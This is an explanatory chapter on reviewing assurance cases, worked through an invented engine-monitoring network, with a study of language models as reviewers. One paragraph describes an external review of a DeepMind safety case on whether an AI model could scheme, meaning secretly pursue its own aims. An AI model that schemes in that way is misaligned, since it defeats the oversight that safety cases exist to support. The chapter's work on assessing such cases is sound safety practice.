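An argument is easier to attack if its author writes down every step. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) did this in a set of argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each step is one of five types, which they call blocks, and needs a side claim to justify it. The table applies the blocks to the engine network.

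| Block | Step in the engine case | Side claim to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: make a vague claim precise | "Reliable" becomes "misses at most 5% of damage cases" | A 5% miss rate is low enough |
| Decomposition: divide a claim into parts | The network works on each of three engine types | The customer has no other types |
| Substitution: argue from an equivalent object | Results from one engine type apply to another | The two types are alike in every way that affects the warnings |
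| Calculation: work out a value | A perfect score on 60 cases gives an upper limit of 4.9% | The cases are independent |
| Evidence incorporation: support a claim directly | An inspection report shows that a bearing was damaged | The inspector could recognise the damage |

The fourth side claim is false, and an engineer with no statistical training could have objected to it if the company had written it down.

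Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their own diagrams to save space, but say that users would have to state and justify them in a real application. They describe the templates as scaffolding rather than blanks to fill in, and expect a case to gain claims and evidence as users deal with defeaters.

### Searching for defeaters

There are two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a damaged bearing from a day without a warning. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true, such as the unchecked labels on healthy engines. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for missing hazards, personal bias and gaps in the tests. They also held two workshops where outside experts challenged the templates.

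Another method is to write a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion. For the engine network, it might run as follows:

1. An engineer hears an odd noise and reduces the load.
2. The network has learned to respond to the lower load.
3. It therefore warns only when somebody already suspects damage.
4. The warning does not help the crew.

The company can test this on the 12 known failures by comparing the time of each one's first warning with the time the load fell. If every warning came before the load fell, step 2 cannot explain those warnings. If most came afterwards, the counter-case is stronger than the case.

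*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a fuller procedure. The Google DeepMind case concerned whether an AI model was capable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, weighed the evidence and challenged the theory behind it. Finally, they brainstormed counter-cases and developed the three most promising. Reading separately takes little effort and helps prevent the first person to speak in a meeting from setting the direction for everyone else.

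The reviewers also used confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A network that misses 1% of failures would detect all 12 in the engine test 89% of the time. One that misses 20% would do so only 7% of the time, so detecting all 12 is good evidence against a miss rate that high. But a network that misses 6%, which breaks the requirement, would still detect all 12 almost half the time, so the test can hardly distinguish it from one that misses 1%.

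### Defeaters answered, accepted or left open

Chen and colleagues say that the people writing an assurance case must address each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. A defeater remains open until they do.

| Defeater | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Days from one engine were in both the training and test sets | Answered | The company separated the data by engine, retrained the network and got the same result on the failures it had kept out |
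| A sensor may fail between monthly checks | Accepted | A failed sensor leaves the ship with its normal inspections for at most a month, and the shipowner has agreed to this in writing |
| Engines labelled healthy may have had damage | Open | Nobody has inspected a sample |

The first two statuses in this invented example depend on work the company would have to do. To answer a defeater, it needs evidence that the doubt is mistaken or a change that removes the problem. To accept one, it has to show that the possible harm is limited, and someone with authority has to agree to bear the risk.

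The easiest way to misuse the system is to list an open defeater as an accepted risk. A reviewer can catch this by asking how much harm would follow if the doubt proved correct. A failed sensor would mean a month without the network's help. The shipowner can't tell how large a risk the unchecked labels pose, because nobody knows how many failures the network missed.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts the doubts that remain into four groups. The first three come from Bloomfield and Rushby:

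- deductiveness doubt, about whether a conclusion follows from the claims below it
- evidential doubt, about the quality or amount of the evidence
- interior doubt, about a step that is logically valid but unsound in this use
- contextual doubt, about conditions outside the case, such as a change of fuel.

Monitoring in use can help with the last group. Small doubts also add up, so the team has to judge their combined effect. If a case contains 20 independent doubts, each with a 1% chance of defeating the main claim, there is an 18% chance that at least one will.

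Assurance 2.0 aims for what its developers call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. That is hard to achieve for a statistical claim. If the engine network detected 59 failures in a row and then missed the sixtieth, the upper limit on its miss rate would rise from just under 5% to 7.7%. The company should therefore record in advance which new results would reverse its decision.

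Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that they look separately at the support for the claims, the attempts to defeat them and the doubts that remain. With enough good evidence, a single score could be high despite a fatal doubt.

### How well review works

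Two of the published cases described earlier contain problems that a reviewer would not find by checking only that every claim has evidence. Lee and colleagues compared the wrong number with their limit, and SMIRK's overall miss rate did not show how often it missed the road worker. A reviewer could find these problems by recalculating Lee and colleagues' result and calculating SMIRK's miss rate for each type of pedestrian.

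Long cases are hard to review carefully. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that an air traffic control case can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. The paper also describes a four-step review method by the safety researcher Tim Kelly, in which each step is harder than the one before. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks its structure, checks that its wording is clear and complete, and finally tries to defeat it. If the argument is hard to find among the documents, reviewers may spend their time on presentation and never reach the last step.

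Practitioners disagree about how far to trust review. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), one participant considers open discussion between reviewers and authors the best way to gain confidence, while another worries that people rely on peer review too much. Many use checklists to help them notice omissions. Some would remove resolved defeaters from the final case, because readers unfamiliar with the method might see them as weaknesses. But that would also remove the best evidence that anyone had looked for problems, so it would be better to add a short introduction explaining the method.

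#### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could take over some of this work. They gave four models four published cases, covering two car systems, a pump for pain medication and a messaging server. Each model reviewed every case against each of Kelly's four steps, using three prompt styles with five repetitions of each, which produced 960 reviews.

The models hardly agreed on individual cases, although their average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 would mean complete agreement and 0 no more than chance. Averages can hide such differences. For example, if one model rates two cases 2 and 4, and another rates them 4 and 2, both average 3.

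All four models found some real problems, such as an unsupported claim about the pump, but they also missed some and reported others that didn't exist. For example, the pump's case uses the label G3 for two claims, only one of which lacks evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. None of the models consistently found every unsupported claim. Ordinary software could do that reliably by listing the boxes with nothing beneath them.

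The study cannot show what share of serious flaws the models found, because it had no agreed list of errors to compare the reviews with and one researcher rated all of them. Newer models may do better. For now, a language model can suggest defeaters for a person to investigate, but if it finds none, that is weak evidence that the case is sound.

#### A trial of third-party review

Kim and colleagues went beyond the written argument by interviewing four people about the document-tagging tool and seven about the housing tool. The company had built the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and had not adequately consulted the intended users. They received the tool poorly, and the company never deployed it. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed why the project failed.

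However, the researchers applied their own framework and collected no data on the models' performance, and the company had already abandoned the tagging tool. The trial shows that outside interviewers can find organisational problems, but not that finding them makes systems safer. One expert interviewee could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to such a review. Without a legal duty or pressure from customers, the companies that most need outside review may be the least likely to ask for it.

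### When to refuse deployment

A company, customer or authority should refuse the proposed use if any of the following is true:

- Nobody can state the main claim, or how much harm would be acceptable.
- An open defeater could overturn the main claim, and no independent safeguard would prevent the harm.
- The missing evidence can come only from exposing people to the very risk in question.
- Reviewers cannot see the evidence they need.
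- Nobody would notice that the system had started to fail, or nobody could stop it in time.
- The only people who have accepted the remaining risk are those who profit from the deployment.

The fourth rule matters when a supplier keeps its data or test results secret. Kim and colleagues have a separate grade for this, "inadequate access", so reviewers do not have to guess whether the system is good or bad. For deployment decisions, this grade should count the same as missing evidence. Otherwise, a supplier could do better by hiding a poor result than by showing it.

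Refusal can also cause harm if current practice is dangerous. Suppose ships already lose engines to bearing damage that inspections do not find. Keeping the network ashore would leave that risk unchanged. This is a good reason to try the network alongside the existing inspections, where it might catch some of the damage, but not to reduce the inspections before the evidence is ready.

### The verdict on the engine network

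The company's 12 failures do not support the claim that the network misses at most 5% of damage cases. They are enough to justify using the network on diesel engines if it only advises and the crews keep all their inspections. On ammonia engines, the company can only record the network's outputs for now.

| | Diesel engines | Ammonia engines |
|---|---|---|
| Use supported now | Engineers see the warnings | The company records the outputs and does not show them to the crew |
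| Inspections | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Claim supported | The network does not make existing inspections less effective, as long as their logs show no decline | The trial does not make existing inspections less effective |
| Independent failures tested | 12, all detected | None |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 22% | None |
| Failures still needed for a 5% limit | At least 47, all detected | At least 59, all detected and all from ammonia engines |
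| Main open defeaters | Engines labelled healthy may have had damage; the network may respond to a lower load | The same two; damage may produce different measurements |
| Also needed before anyone reduces inspections | A reason for the 5% limit; a limit on false alarms; an independent way to detect missed damage | The same three; a lock that prevents engineers from opening an engine containing ammonia |
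| Who has to accept the risk | Shipowner and classification society | Shipowner, classification society and national authority |
| When to stop and review | A missed failure, a decline in inspections, or a change to the engine, sensors or network | The same events, or readings outside the agreed bounds |

The 47 diesel failures don't have to come from ammonia engines, but they don't count towards the 59 needed for ammonia. That number rises to 299 if the limit for ammonia ships falls to 1%.

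The figure of 47 is also a minimum, because it is enough only if every damage case falls within the tested conditions. With the out-of-scope cases in the earlier example, the company would need 77 more failures instead of 47. If the network misses one of the planned 47, the company cannot claim 5% and has to design a new test.

At the failure rate assumed earlier, 100 diesel engines would take almost five years to produce 47 failures. Old records that the developers have never seen could shorten the wait, and a well-tested oil-temperature alarm might let the crews reduce some inspections sooner.
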